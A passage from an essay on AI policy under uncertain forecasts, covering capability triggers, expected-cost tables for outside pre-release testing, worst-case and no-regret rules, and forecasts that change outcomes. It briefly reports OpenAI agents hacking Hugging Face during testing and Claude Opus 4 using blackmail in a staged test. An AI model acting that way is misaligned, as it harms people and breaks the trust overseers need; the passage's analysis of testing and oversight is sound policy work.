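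The review proposes that governments reconsider plans based on a long timeline if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. In November 2026, METR put the 50% time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, this horizon would reach two working weeks (80 hours) around May 2027.

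The trigger for AI research shows how hard it is to write a clear threshold. In August 2026, AI did 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only broad human oversight, about halfway to the threshold. But AI had already written over 80% of the company's approved code by May, so someone who measured automation by code could say Anthropic had passed the threshold months earlier.

Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic trip wires for similar reasons. AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Triggers also have to allow for how long governments take to act. If a law needs 18 months to pass and come into force (an invented figure), time horizons that double every 3.6 months will grow 32-fold in the meantime. The review therefore recommends that safety measures respond to what AI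 can do in tests, before companies release it. Policies on jobs can wait for measurable effects, but governments need to set up support such as retraining programmes in advance.

Sarma and colleagues disclose that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of the review's text. The researchers gave direction, checked facts and revised. They caught citations to papers that don't exist, and each researcher checked every reference.

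The review still contains at least one error. It repeats Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' predictions about AI were indistinguishable from other people's, but that finding came from a spreadsheet mistake. A human writer could easily have repeated it too, and the advice about scenarios and triggers doesn't depend on it.

### Weighing expected costs

Suppose a government is deciding whether to require outside tests of the most capable AI models before companies release them. It could multiply the cost of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the lowest total.

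In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this rule to AI safety in general. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per person. In most cases Jones modelled, it was worth spending at least 1% of GDP every year to reduce the risk, even when he placed no value on future generations. The exceptions mostly combined a low risk with spending that did little to reduce it.

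For outside tests, suppose they cost the US $5 billion a year including delays, or $370 billion by 2100. If Americans died in the same proportion as everyone else, a catastrophe that killed 10% of people would kill about 34 million of them, a loss of $340 trillion at $10 million each. The tests are worthwhile if

risk × share of catastrophes prevented × $340 trillion > $370 billion

| Catastrophes that tests prevent | Risk above which tests are worthwhile | Worthwhile at 4%? | Worthwhile at 8%? |
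|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.1% | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 50 | 5.4% | No | Yes |
| 1 in 200 | 22% | No | No |

The dispute about the speed of AI progress, which accounts for the difference between 4% and 8%, changes the decision only in the middle row. The decision depends more on how well the tests work, and there is little evidence about that. Studying the tests might therefore help a government more than another survey about the probability of catastrophe.

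The rule also depends on values, so two governments that agree on every forecast could still make opposite decisions. In lecture slides, Jones considers AI that would greatly speed up economic growth but might kill everyone. A person who values each doubling of income equally would accept a 33% risk of extinction. People who gain less from extra wealth would accept 2% or less, though some of them would accept 25% if AI also halved death rates.

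Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if someone treats extinction as an unlimited loss, even a tiny probability of it outweighs every other concern, so expected losses can justify almost anything. The calculation for tests avoids this by counting only deaths among a population the size of today's.

### Guarding against the worst case

A government that distrusts all the probabilities could focus on avoiding disaster. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson imagines scientists who tell an agency that a new technology could do enormous harm but can't say how likely that harm is. Tokson argues that policymakers should address such risks now, even though they are hard to quantify.

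In its strict form, the worst-case rule compares the worst possible outcome of each option and ignores probability. It can't help decide whether to use outside tests, because a dangerous model could still slip through, making the worst outcome the same with or without them. The rule doesn't clearly favor a complete ban either, because a rival that ignored the ban might build the dangerous system first, or people might die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure.

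A looser version treats safety measures as insurance and would probably support the tests. But someone would still have to decide which disasters are credible enough to insure against and how much to spend, which requires at least a rough estimate of their probability.

Thinking about the worst case helps in designing tests. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so a test just before release would have come too late. A government worried about loss of control would therefore want outsiders to test models before companies use them heavily inside their own systems.

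### Measures that help under every forecast

The remaining rule is to choose measures that do some good whichever forecast is right. Narayanan and Kapoor call these "no regret" policies and include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems and more technical expertise in government. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* similarly recommends stronger cybersecurity and institutions. Some policies fail this test, such as open model releases, which Narayanan and Kapoor favor but admit could make a superintelligence harder to control.

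Modest outside tests fit this rule well. Even if AI never threatens anyone's survival, testers can find security flaws and give defenders time to fix them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild intervention that could help defenders this way.

They object much more strongly to licensing and to bans on openly published models. They argue that rivals can match the leading models within months, so such restrictions would gain little time and would have to become steadily harsher. A requirement to test models and publish the results would probably help under most forecasts. A government power to block a release is harder to defend if the risk turns out to be negligible.

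This rule can exclude measures that are essential if the danger is real. A measure that would be vital if the risk were 10% but wasteful if it were negligible does not help under every forecast. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also objects to the idea that governments can set some risks aside as speculative or wait until they are more immediate.

"No regret" policies are still the best place to start, because they depend least on the forecasts. For anything more costly or restrictive, governments have to weigh probabilities, however rough.

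### Forecasts that change the future

A forecast about AI, unlike a weather forecast, can affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues compare this to Moore's law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips. The industry then adopted it as a roadmap, and companies worked to keep up with it because they expected their competitors to do so. Forecasts that AGI is near can similarly attract money and talent, and so make it arrive sooner.

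Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026) that people who warn about AI gave AI companies free publicity, encouraged the race with China and persuaded the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. When Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for drones without human oversight, the Pentagon turned to OpenAI. Marcus suspects that hype about AGI partly explains why officials were so aggressive.

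This is plausible but hard to test, because companies and governments also had ordinary commercial and military reasons to want AI. Marcus's claim that the warnings oversold the technology looks weaker after AI's results in mathematics later that year. But even accurate warnings could have encouraged a race. An official who hears that AI may soon be powerful enough to overthrow governments could decide to slow it down, or to get it before anyone else does.

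Forecasts may also affect how AI models behave. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in a staged test, and Anthropic blamed internet text about evil AI. If the company is right, written warnings about hostile AI could make such behaviour slightly more likely, unless developers correct for it in training.

A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Some of LEAP's forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt new safety rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, and a widely believed forecast might do the same. Suppose the risk is 10% if nobody responds, and that each percentage point in a published forecast prompts safeguards that remove a twentieth of that risk. A forecaster who publishes 10% then causes the risk to fall to 5%, and the forecast is too high. To be right after publication, the forecast *p* must satisfy

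*p* = 10% × (1 − 5*p*)

which gives about 6.7%. A government deciding whether to introduce the safeguards needs the other number, the 10% risk if it does nothing.
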